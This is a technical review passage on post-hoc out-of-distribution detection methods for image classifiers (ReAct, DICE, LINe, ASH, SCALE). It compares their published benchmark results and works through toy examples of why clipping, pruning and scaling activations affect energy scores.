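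In the profiles for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the highest-ranked activations were stronger for OOD inputs than for ID inputs and the lowest-ranked were weaker, which supports the idea behind ReAct. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite pattern. The table compares the profiles with the average AUROC that Guglielmo and Masana measured with and without ReAct. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

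| Training data | Network | Strongest OOD activations compared with ID | AUROC, energy | AUROC, energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | weaker | 90.00% | 89.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | weaker on average | 80.15% | 80.52% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | weaker on average | 87.51% | 88.13% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | stronger | 84.03% | 87.15% |

ReAct improved AUROC by about three points where OOD inputs had the strongest activations, and changed it by less than one point elsewhere. Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the profile depends more on the model than on the data, since all three ResNet-18 networks have the same pattern. But the ImageNet network differs from them in both architecture and number of classes, so these four cases can't separate their effects. Profiles from a ResNet-18 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would help separate them.

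Earlier work gave a reason to expect weak responses to unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then tested them on increasingly rotated or noisy images. The signal in the later layers shrank as the distortion increased.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to a layer's trained weights, which respond strongly to a limited set of patterns that are common in training inputs. Distorted inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer, until constants such as the biases largely determine the output. The researchers found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network. Their experiments also involve a different kind of unfamiliarity from most of the test sets here, because a rotated digit still belongs to a known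 class. Even so, the results agree with the CIFAR-10 profile and are evidence against a general rule that unfamiliar inputs cause high activations.

The effect of clipping may also depend on the type of unfamiliar input. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the best way to alter activations varies with the OOD distribution, and associates clipping high values with noisier OOD data.

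Lowering high activations can help even when familiar inputs produce the strongest ones. Guglielmo and Masana tested a form of clipping with a separate ceiling for each rank, equal to the average ID activation at that rank. The table shows the mean energy score before and after clipping, with the standard deviation in brackets. The OOD figures are averages over several test sets.

| Training data | ID before | ID after | OOD before | OOD after | Change in AUROC |
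|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.09 (1.51) | 8.47 (1.05) | 5.96 (1.69) | 5.87 (1.42) | +1.53 points |
| ImageNet | 17.16 (4.38) | 16.16 (3.29) | 12.31 (2.48) | 11.85 (1.96) | +2.01 points |

On both datasets, the average score fell more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, the opposite of what ReAct's derivation predicts. The gap between the averages narrowed from 3.13 to 2.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.85 to 4.31 on ImageNet. Detection still improved because the scores within each group varied less, so the groups overlapped less. Zhu and colleagues had made a similar argument for BATS. The same effect could explain part of ReAct's benefit, although ReAct uses one ceiling for all ranks and may shift the averages differently.

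## Why does removing output weights help?

DICE, short for directed sparsification, sets most of the output weights to zero before computing the score and leaves the activations unchanged. Sun and Li (2021) developed it after examining how the units of a CIFAR-10 network contribute to the logit for "airplane". On familiar images, a small subset of units supplied most of the logit. On house numbers from SVHN, many other units also contributed, by amounts that varied widely from image to image. DICE removes the weights that connect those other units to the logit.

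### The procedure

A weight's contribution to a logit is the weight multiplied by its unit's activation. DICE ranks the weights by their average contribution on ID data:

1. Run ID images through the network and average each unit's activation.
2. Multiply every output weight by its unit's average activation.
3. Keep the k weights with the largest products in the whole table, and set the rest to zero.
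4. For each new input, compute the logits from the masked weights and the original activations, then take the energy score.

The masked logits are z = (M ⊙ W)a + b, where M is 1 for each kept weight and 0 for each removed one, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Sun and Li chose the share of weights to remove using images of pure noise, as with ReAct. They removed 90% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 70% for ImageNet. Removing 70% leaves about 614,000 of a ResNet-50's two million output weights.

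In the constructed five-unit network, the familiar input can stand in for the ID average:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to class A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to class B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Pruning five of the ten weights leaves the five with a positive contribution. The familiar input's energy score stays at 4.55. The unfamiliar input loses unit 5's contribution, so its logits become 0 and 1 and its score falls from 5.31 to 1.31. Clipping at 2 lowered the score only to 2.31, because unit 5 still added 1 to each logit.

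DICE ignores units that ID data rarely use, however strongly they fire, but it doesn't limit extreme activations in the units that ID data do use. Suppose another unfamiliar input has an activation of 8 in unit 1, 1 in unit 4 and 0 elsewhere. DICE keeps the weight on unit 1, so the score is 8.00, well above the familiar input's 4.55. Clipping activations at 2 reduces the score to 2.31.

The example exaggerates the role of idle units, since few of a ResNet-50's units are idle on ID data as a whole. The ReAct experiments showed that the units' average activations are nearly equal, so multiplying the weights by these averages hardly changes how the weights rank. On this network, DICE therefore comes close to keeping the largest positive weights and removing the rest.

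### Results, alone and with clipping

On ImageNet, DICE lowered a ResNet-50's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75%. This is slightly worse than ReAct, but the two methods have different strengths:

| Test set | Energy | ReAct | DICE | DICE with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 25.63% | 18.64% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 35.15% | 25.45% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 46.49% | 36.86% |
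| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 31.72% | 28.07% |
| Average | 58.41% | 31.43% | 34.75% | 27.25% |

Adding DICE to ReAct lowers the average by about four points, and all of that improvement comes from Textures. The combination is slightly worse than ReAct alone on SUN and Places.

On the CIFAR datasets, Sun and Li used a DenseNet-101, whose penultimate layer has 342 units. DICE lowered average FPR95 from 26.55% to 20.83% for CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 49.72% for CIFAR-100. ReAct's averages were 26.45% and 62.27%.

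*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) tested DICE with ReAct on the same CIFAR networks. For CIFAR-10, the combination lowered FPR95 further, to 16.48%. For CIFAR-100, average FPR95 barely changed, at 49.57%, and AUROC fell from 87.23% to 85.07%. FPR95 changed much more on some individual datasets, improving from 65.04% to 41.54% on Textures but worsening from 79.58% to 94.05% on Places.

### The choice of weights

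If having fewer weights were enough, any method of removing them would help. Sun and Li compared several methods on ImageNet, each removing 70% of the weights or units:

| What is removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| random weights | 76.28% | 76.55% |
| random units | 83.91% | 64.98% |
| units with the smallest weights overall | 90.80% | 49.15% |
| weights closest to zero | 52.81% | 87.08% |
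| weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75% | 90.77% |

Removing weights at random makes detection much worse. Removing the weights closest to zero, a standard way to compress networks, helps a little. That method keeps large negative weights, whereas DICE removes them first because activations in these networks can't be negative, so a negative weight always contributes negatively.

Those negative weights account for most of DICE's benefit. Sun and Li varied the share of weights removed and also measured how well the masked network classifies ImageNet images:

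| Share removed | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.55% | 58.41% | 75.20% |
| 10% | 21.92% | 40.25% | 73.38% |
| 30% | 21.75% | 34.70% | 73.57% |
| 50% | 21.76% | 34.58% | 73.80% |
| 70% | 21.76% | 34.75% | 73.82% |
| 90% | 21.76% | 40.10% | 73.36% |
| 99% | 57.57% | 75.79% | 63.28% |

Removing the lowest 10% of output weights achieves about three quarters of the full gain on ImageNet and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, results hardly change as the share removed rises from 30% to 90%, presumably because the weights in that range contribute almost nothing.

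The lowest 10% of contributions are almost certainly all negative. Removing a negative contribution raises a logit, so removing them can't lower any input's energy score. DICE must therefore improve detection by raising the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, by making scores less scattered, or both. The five-unit network has no negative weights, so it can't show this effect.

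The wide range of good values may not carry over to other detectors. *GradPCA* (2025) adds a DICE-style mask to a detector that analyses gradients. The best share to remove varied considerably between settings, and the mask usually made little difference.

### Does lower variance explain the gain?

Sun and Li explain DICE with a lemma about variance. Let v₁, …, v_m be the contributions to one class's logit for a random OOD input, in ascending order of their average on ID data, and let σ_i² be the variance of v_i. If the contributions are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Removing the t lowest-ranked contributions therefore reduces the logit's variance by

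σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_t²

The lemma holds for any t contributions, including randomly chosen ones. Random removal also lowers the variance, but it raised FPR95 on ImageNet by 18 points. Detection depends on the difference between average ID and OOD scores relative to the spread of those scores, and the lemma covers only the spread.

Suppose a score is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed contributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both ID and OOD inputs. The average ID score is 10 points higher than the average OOD score.

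| Contributions kept | Difference in averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 92% |
| 30 that carry 30% of the difference | 3 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 30 that carry all of the difference | 10 | 2.7 | 99.5% |

Both smaller sets have the same reduced variance, but only one improves detection. Random removal typically gives a result like the one in the middle row. DICE works only if the weights it keeps preserve the signal from ID inputs.

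Sun and Li's measurements indicate that removing output weights widens the gap between the largest logits of ID and OOD inputs. On the CIFAR-100 network, the largest logit was on average 6.67 higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs with all weights in place, and 7.92 higher with 90% of the weights removed. The difference was also above 6.67 at every intermediate setting, though it didn't rise steadily.

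The assumption of independence is less secure. When contributions are correlated, removing one can increase the variance. For example, if two contributions vary but always cancel out, removing one makes the sum vary. Sun and Li measured the covariances for the "airplane" logit on SVHN and found that most were close to zero. But 342 units form 58,311 pairs, so even small covariances can add up. The covariances among the kept units alone added 2.2 to the logit's variance. With all covariances included, DICE still reduced the variance by 4.6, so the lemma's conclusion held in this case.

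Lower variance may also help widen the difference in averages. The largest of many random logits tends to be higher when they are more spread out, and this raises the energy score. If an unfamiliar input has 1,000 independent, normally distributed logits with the same mean, the largest will be on average about 6.5 above that mean when the standard deviation is 2, and about 3.2 above it when the standard deviation is 1. Real logits aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A familiar input's score depends less on this effect because one class already stands out.

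### Selection on ID data

Another explanation is that DICE removes weights chosen for their low contributions on ID data. Xu and Yang (2024) point out in *ITP* that these weights will generally contribute more on OOD data, because they were not chosen for low contributions there. Suppose the removed contributions to a logit total −10 for a familiar input and −6 for an unfamiliar one. Removing them raises the familiar logit by 10 and the unfamiliar logit by 6, which widens the difference by 4.

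This fits the measured increase from 6.67 to 7.92, but it is only a tendency. DICE also averages each weight's contribution over ID images of all classes, while the energy score depends mainly on the logit of the predicted class. Xu and Yang tested a version that averages only over images of the weight's own class. Its FPR95 on ImageNet was 33.96%, less than one percentage point better than DICE's.

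Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a similar argument for their method, OPNP. Their derivation ignores the sign of the weights, so it predicts that pruning lowers every logit, with a larger drop for OOD inputs. But in their experiments, pruning raised the scores of both ID and OOD inputs.

OPNP ranks a weight by its sensitivity, meaning how much the energy score changes when the weight changes slightly. For the weight that links unit i to class k, this is the average over ID images of

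(probability of class k) × (activation of unit i)

The weight's own value doesn't appear in this product and affects it only through the probability. OPNP removes the weights with the lowest sensitivity and a few with the highest. On ImageNet, this gave an FPR95 of 34.00%, close to DICE's, even though the two methods rank weights differently. Also removing units by the same criterion lowered it to 25.93%. Chen and colleagues had an advantage in tuning because they chose the settings using 50,000 OOD images from a larger version of ImageNet.

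High-sensitivity weights link a class to the units that respond most strongly when the network predicts that class. They matter for familiar inputs, since removing 1% of all weights, starting with the most sensitive, cut classification accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%. But removing just 0.5% improved detection substantially, which is a problem for the idea that a detector should simply keep whatever matters most for ID data.

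### LINe and other masks that depend on the input

DICE uses the same mask for every input. LINe, from Ahn and colleagues, chooses the mask according to the predicted class and adds clipping. It measures a unit's importance to a class with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory: the average effect of adding the unit to every possible combination of the others. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large network, so LINe approximates it by

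|activation × gradient of the output with respect to that activation|

and averages the result over training images of the class. If the output is the logit of that class, the gradient is simply the output weight. The importance is then the absolute value of the contribution that DICE uses, averaged within one class instead of over all ID data.

For a new input, LINe first finds the predicted class with the unmodified network. It then clips the activations, sets those of the units least important to that class to zero, and masks the output weights using a table specific to the class. The energy score comes from the resulting logits. Ahn and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet:

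| Version | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy alone | 58.41% |
| Clipping only | 35.40% |
| Activation and weight pruning, no clipping | 44.88% |
| Clipping and activation pruning | 26.88% |
| Clipping and weight pruning | 23.19% |
| All three (LINe) | 20.70% |

LINe has a lower FPR95 than DICE with ReAct (27.25%), but its lead may partly reflect tuning, because its settings were compared on the test sets. The best setting removed 10% of activations and 10% of weights. Raising either share to 30% increased FPR95, to 25.41% for activations and 28.43% for weights, and the other settings showed no steady trend. On MobileNetV2, LINe led DICE with ReAct by only two points, at 29.60% against 31.64%.

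For CIFAR-100, LINe lowered average FPR95 to 35.67%, from 49.72% with DICE. But on Places, its FPR95 was 88.50%, worse than the 79.20% of plain energy.

Ahn and colleagues interpret clipping as a way to count active units. They found that ImageNet images activate more penultimate units than images from Textures or iNaturalist. With a low clipping ceiling, the score depends more on how many units are active and less on how strongly they respond.

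The Shapley calculation may not be necessary. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) selects important units for each class from the output weights alone, without training data, and reports better results than LINe when it also smooths the logits. The calculation is also slow. Xu and Yang measured 7.3 hours of preparation for LINe on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 hours for ITP, which only averages contributions.

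ITP addresses the weakness in DICE shown by unit 1's activation of 8. It applies a DICE-style mask, then checks the remaining contributions for each new input. If a contribution is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its average for that class, ITP removes the corresponding weight when scoring that input. In the five-unit example, if the standard deviation was below 4, ITP would remove the weight linking unit 1 to class A, and the score would drop from 8.00 to 1.31.

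On ImageNet, the input-specific step alone lowered FPR95 only from 58.41% to 51.38%. The fixed mask alone gave 33.96%, and the two together gave 22.51%. Xu and Yang suggest that noise from unimportant weights hides the benefit of the input-specific step until the mask removes that noise.

### The familiarity hypothesis

DICE is closely related to the idea, proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), that detectors based on logits respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An object from an unknown class activates fewer of the units with positive weights for any known class, so its largest logit is lower.

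To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar image to find which units responded to it. Some units had a positive weight for the predicted class and became less active when the object was blurred. Weaker responses from these units explained almost all of the variation in novelty scores across 857 images of unknown objects.

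Sun and Li argue that DICE strengthens the hypothesis because it keeps the weights tied to the main familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer also tested DICE, however, and found almost no benefit. Their known and unknown classes came from the same dataset, and they compared DICE with the largest logit as a score:

| Dataset | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, DICE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 86.8% |
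| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, easier unknown classes | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, harder unknown classes | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The poor results may be due to the type of unfamiliar input. If unknown objects differ from known ones mainly by activating familiar features more weakly, DICE has little irrelevant activity to remove. House numbers and textures may produce much more of it. The share of weights removed is probably not the reason. It was 90%, higher than the 70% that Sun and Li chose for ImageNet, but DICE still improved detection greatly at 90% in the original ImageNet tests.

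Dietterich and Guyer point out that a detector that relies only on the absence of familiar features can miss a novel object when a familiar one appears in the same image. It can also mistake a partly hidden familiar object for a novel one.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose an "attenuation hypothesis" that small output weights suppress features that could reveal an unknown class. Their detector therefore uses both the original activations and their contributions to the predicted class. It compares both with their averages for that class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled largest logit. In tests on ImageNet with five architectures, the detector performed best when it used both the activations and the contributions.

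DICE discards information that COSTARR uses, but they are compatible because they score that information differently. In the five-unit network, the activation of 8 in unit 5 raises the unfamiliar input's energy score, so removing that unit's weights helps. Under a similarity measure, the same activation is evidence of unfamiliarity, because including it lowers the cosine similarity between the unfamiliar and familiar activations from 0.32 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction.

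## How can a detector improve when most activations are deleted?

ASH, short for activation shaping, keeps an input's strongest activations and sets all the others to zero. ReAct, by contrast, lowers the strongest activations and leaves the others alone. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) deleted up to 90% of a ResNet-50's penultimate-layer activations and detected unfamiliar inputs better than a combination of ReAct and DICE did.

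### The three versions

ASH has one setting, the pruning percentage p. It processes each input as follows:

1. Find t, the p-th percentile of this input's own activations.
2. Add up all the activations to get s₁.
3. Set every activation below t to zero. This leaves n activations, whose sum is s₂.
4. Adjust the n remaining activations. ASH-P ("prune") leaves them as they are, ASH-B ("binarize") sets each of them to s₁/n, and ASH-S ("scale") multiplies each of them by exp(s₁/s₂).
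5. Compute the logits from the result, and then the energy score.

Suppose an input has four activations, p is 50, s₁ is 10 and s₂ is 7. The ASH-S factor is then exp(10/7) ≈ 4.17.

| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| ASH-P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| ASH-B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 16.7 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |

ASH-B preserves the input's total activation but gives every remaining unit the same value. ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the totals before and after pruning. This preserves the ratios between them and raises the total. If activations can't be negative, s₁ is at least as large as s₂, so the factor is at least e, or about 2.72, and it grows with the share of the total that pruning removes.

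Unlike ReAct and DICE, ASH computes everything from the input itself, although someone still has to choose p and the detection threshold.

### Results in the original tests

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and the four-dataset suite, Djurisic and colleagues used p = 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. The table gives FPR95:

| Test set | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
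| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 44.57% | 14.21% | 11.49% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 52.88% | 22.08% | 27.98% |
| Places | 64.92% | 61.79% | 33.45% | 39.78% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 42.06% | 21.17% | 11.93% |
| Average | 58.41% | 50.32% | 22.73% | 22.80% |

DICE with ReAct averaged 27.25%. ASH-B and ASH-S have nearly the same average, but ASH-B does better on the two scene datasets and ASH-S does better on plants and textures. Pruning alone achieves less than a quarter of the gain.

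ASH also worked on the CIFAR datasets with a DenseNet-101, where ASH-S lowered average FPR95 from 26.55% to 15.05% for CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 41.40% for CIFAR-100. On MobileNetV2, however, the best of the three versions, ASH-B, had an FPR95 of 35.66%, which was worse than the 31.64% for DICE with ReAct.

These results use the best-performing values of p, which differ between networks. On a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, ASH-B lowered average FPR95 from 50.40% to 47.08% with p = 65 and to 30.38% with p = 90. On VGG-16, ASH-B reached 32.20% with p = 65, compared with 54.33% for energy, while ASH-S reached only 52.09% with its usual p = 90.

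### Which units are active, and how strongly?

An input's activations carry information about which units respond and about how strongly they do so. ASH-B appears to keep only the former, but it also keeps the total. With n units each set to s₁/n, the logit of class k is

z_k = s₁ × (average weight for class k over the remaining units) + b_k

The average weight is high when most of the strongest units support the same class. The detector then multiplies this average by the total s₁, so two inputs with the same strongest units can still have different scores.

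A more extreme variant, ASH-RAND, also removes the total. After pruning, it replaces each remaining activation with a random number between 0 and 10. At p = 65, about 717 of the 2,048 units remain. Their random values add up to about 3,600 for every input, typically varying by only 2%, so almost nothing about the original activations survives except which units were strongest. Djurisic and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 45.37%, 13 points better than energy computed from the intact activations, which shows that knowing which units are strongest is informative by itself.

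ASH-RAND becomes less useful as fewer units remain. Its FPR95 was 51.24% at p = 80 and 59.35% at p = 90. The second figure is slightly worse than plain energy's, although the paper describes ASH-RAND as consistently better. The decline may be because random errors average out less well over 205 units than over 717.

The published ablations also make it possible to compare four treatments at p = 90. All four keep the same units of the ResNet-50 and differ only in the values they give them:

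| Values of the remaining 10% | Total activation | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| random (ASH-RAND) | nearly the same for all inputs | 59.35% | 87.88% |
| original values × s₁/s₂ | as before pruning | 36.72% | 92.31% |
| one constant, s₁/n (ASH-B) | as before pruning | 27.58% | 94.24% |
| original values × exp(s₁/s₂) (ASH-S) | higher than before | 22.80% | 95.12% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same active units and the same total activation. Multiplying by s₁/s₂ restores the original total exactly, as ASH-B does. Making the values equal lowers FPR95 by nine points, so the differences in strength among the top 10% of units hurt detection more than they help it here. This fits the ReAct results, since making the values equal also removes the extreme ones.

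ASH-B improves on ASH-RAND by 32 points. Part of that may come from restoring each input's total, a quantity similar to the multiplier that Hassan and colleagues use. The rest may come from removing the random noise. Giving every input the same constant would separate the two effects.

Evidence from a different kind of network also suggests that knowing which units are active isn't enough. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the transformer's final representation as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each ImageNet class had its own core features, with little overlap between classes.

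The iNaturalist images that the transformer misclassified as plant pots activated the core features of the plant pot class and hardly any core features of an unrelated class, rosehip. But they activated the plant pot features more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. A detector that used only which features were active could miss such images. Oh and colleagues measured features learned by the autoencoder, not individual units, so this isn't a direct test of ASH.

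The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) used activation patterns to recognise unfamiliar inputs before ASH did. It stored the patterns that training data produced and raised a warning if a new input's pattern differed from all of them in too many units. ASH relies on the output weights, rather than stored patterns, to show whether the strongest units belong together.

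### Linear or exponential scaling

The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the factor that multiplies the remaining activations. Using exp(s₁/s₂) instead of s₁/s₂ lowers FPR95 from 36.72% to 22.80%, so the overall strength of the activations matters a lot, even though the fine differences between the strongest units don't help.

The exponential in ASH-S exaggerates differences between inputs. Suppose the remaining activations hold half of the total for one input and a third for another. Linear scaling would use factors of 2 and 3, so the second factor would be 1.5 times as large as the first. Exponential scaling uses factors of 7.4 and 20.1, so the second is 2.7 times as large. ASH-S therefore scales up inputs more when their activity is spread over many units, which improves detection only if those inputs are mostly familiar.

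Retests by Guglielmo and Masana on OpenOOD show that the reward can go to the wrong inputs. They tuned p for each method using separate OOD data and measured these average AUROCs:

| Training data | Network | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 77.50% | 82.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 79.79% | 81.52% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 89.24% | 90.51% |
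| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 88.75% | 89.68% |

The ImageNet result confirms the original finding, but on CIFAR-10 ASH-S lowers performance by seven points, whereas the original tests, which used a different network and other test sets, showed a clear gain. This may be partly because the CIFAR-10 network's activity was more evenly spread for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, so ASH-S would tend to give OOD inputs the larger factor. But ASH-S helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where the networks had similar activation profiles.

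The results in the ASH-B column may be for a slightly different method. Guglielmo and Masana define ASH-B with the mean of the remaining activations, s₂/n, instead of s₁/n. If their code does the same, it discards the pruned activations' share of the total.

### A threshold for each input

ASH could use one pruning threshold for all inputs, as ReAct uses one ceiling. Djurisic and colleagues tested this by taking the p-th percentile over all training activations. The table gives average FPR95 for the ResNet-50:

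| p | ASH-S, own threshold | ASH-S, global threshold | ASH-B, own threshold | ASH-B, global threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31.64% | 64.68% | 22.39% | 60.19% |
| 80 | 26.59% | 60.84% | 24.04% | 53.63% |
| 90 | 22.80% | 54.74% | 27.58% | 48.25% |
| 95 | 25.97% | 49.94% | 32.64% | 44.38% |
| 99 | 40.49% | 44.24% | 45.43% | 41.70% |

A separate threshold for each input works far better than a global threshold at most settings, and at p = 70 the global threshold is worse than not pruning. At p = 99, however, ASH-B has a lower FPR95 with the global threshold.

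If each input has its own threshold, they all keep the same number of units, about 205 at p = 90. With a global threshold, inputs with stronger activations keep more units. The example input has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a second input might have half those values: 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With separate thresholds at p = 50, both keep the same two units and get the same ASH-S factor. After pruning and rescaling, their activations total 29.2 and 14.6, so the first input is still twice as strong.

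With a global threshold of 1.8, the first input keeps three units and gets a factor of 3.04, while the second keeps one and gets a factor of 12.18. Their totals become 27.3 and 24.4, so the difference in strength almost disappears. This would harm detection if familiar inputs tend to be stronger overall. It can't be the only problem, because ASH-B also does much worse with a global threshold at most settings, even though it has no such factor and preserves every input's total. Whether a unit is among its input's strongest appears to be more informative than whether it exceeds a fixed level.

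### Earlier layers

Djurisic and colleagues also applied ASH just before the last ReLU of each of the ResNet-50's four stages. All versions in the table use p = 90, and accuracy is the share of ImageNet images that the modified network classifies correctly:

| Placement | Version | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | ASH-P | 93.55% | 28.57% |
| stage 2 | ASH-P | 70.45% | 62.78% |
| stage 3 | ASH-P | 63.38% | 75.36% |
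| stage 3 | ASH-S | 98.51% | 5.21% |
| stage 4 | ASH-B | 33.74% | 75.70% |
| stage 4 | ASH-S | 34.69% | 75.83% |
| penultimate layer | ASH-S | 22.80% | 74.98% |
| nowhere | none | 58.41% | 76.13% |

At stage 4, each unit has a separate value for each position in the image, and the network averages these values later. Pruning at this stage selects values by position as well as by unit. It still improves detection substantially, but by about 12 points less than pruning the averages does.

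The effect of scaling depends on the layers that follow. Deleting 90% of the values in stage 3 lowers accuracy by less than one point, but scaling the remaining ones ruins the classifier. Only the output weights and biases come after the penultimate layer. Multiplying all its activations by the same number multiplies every logit by that number, apart from the bias, so the predicted class rarely changes. Stage 3 feeds into another stage of layers, whose biases and normalisation constants are fitted to values of the usual size.

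Before a ReLU, activations can also be negative, which can make s₁ smaller than s₂ or even negative. The factor exp(s₁/s₂) can then be below 1, so ASH-S would amplify some inputs and shrink others. At stage 4 this does little harm to classification, because averaging and the output layer follow almost directly.

### The redundancy conjecture

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that ASH works because large networks "overdo" feature representation. Such networks have far more parameters than the task needs, so they compute many features that are redundant for classification. These extra features may help with other tasks, but they could also make it harder to distinguish familiar data from unfamiliar data. On this view, ASH cleans up the features after training. The researchers also describe ASH-P as a ReLU with an adjustable cut-off, since it sets values below t to zero instead of values below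 0. That description is useful, but it doesn't explain why detection improves.

There is good evidence that the representation is redundant for classification. With ASH-RAND at p = 65, the ResNet-50 still classified 72.16% of ImageNet images correctly, even though its 717 strongest units held random values. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced every positive activation in the last convolutional layer of a small CIFAR-10 network with the same constant, without pruning any activations, and accuracy stayed close to its original level.

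In a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, knowing which units are among the strongest is much more informative than knowing which are positive. The percentiles from the ReAct experiments imply that at least 90% of ID activations there are positive. With no pruning at all, ASH-B gives every unit the same value, which makes the classifier useless.

Redundancy can explain why deleting so many activations does little harm to classification, but not why it improves detection. At stage 3, ASH-P preserved nearly all of the accuracy but worsened detection, raising FPR95 from 58.41% to 63.38%. Removing units at random also made detection much worse in Sun and Li's tests, so simplification alone doesn't explain the improvement either. A full explanation has to account for why the weaker activations, in the layer where pruning helps, make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

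Djurisic and colleagues acknowledged that they had not settled the question. They suggested testing the conjecture by checking whether simplified representations also help in other areas, such as transfer learning, where a network trained for one task is adapted to another. They also publicly asked for explanations of why ASH works and invited contributors to work on future versions of the paper. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) responded that scaling produces the benefit and that pruning makes detection worse.

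## Does the benefit come from pruning or from scaling?

Xu and colleagues tested the pruning and scaling steps of ASH-S separately and found that only scaling helped. Their method, SCALE, multiplies every activation without pruning any.

SCALE's success is hard to square with ReAct's. Clipping improves detection by lowering the strongest activations, and scaling improves it by raising them.

### The scaling factor

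SCALE uses the same ratio as ASH-S:

r = Q / Q_p

Q is the sum of all the input's activations, and Q_p is the sum of those above the input's own p-th percentile. SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r), recomputes the logits and takes their energy score.

With rectified activations and p = 85, r ranges from 1, when the top 15% of units hold all the activation, to about 6.7, when all units are about equally active.

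In the constructed five-unit network, let Q_p cover the two strongest units. The familiar input's activations (2, 2, 1, 1 and 0) add up to 6 and its top two add up to 4, so r is 1.5. The unfamiliar input has only two active units, with activations of 1 and 8, so r is 1. These are the energy scores:

| Treatment | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.55 | 5.31 | −0.8 |
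| pruning alone | 4.02 | 5.31 | −1.3 |
| pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 17.93 | 13.66 | 4.3 |
| scaling alone (SCALE) | 20.17 | 13.66 | 6.5 |

Pruning makes the error worse, because it removes some of the familiar input's support for class A and removes nothing from the unfamiliar input. Scaling puts the inputs in the right order, because it multiplies the familiar input's activations by 4.48 and the unfamiliar input's by only 2.72.

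Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that the largest logit makes up a growing share of the energy score as the factor increases. The proof assumes that the biases are zero and the largest logit is positive. On a ResNet-50, scaling raised this share from 97.6% to 100.0% for ID inputs and from 92.3% to 99.9% for OOD inputs. SCALE's score is therefore very close to exp(r) × z_max, and it ranks inputs by

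r + log(z_max)

Raising r by 0.1 has the same effect on the ranking as raising the largest logit by about a tenth.

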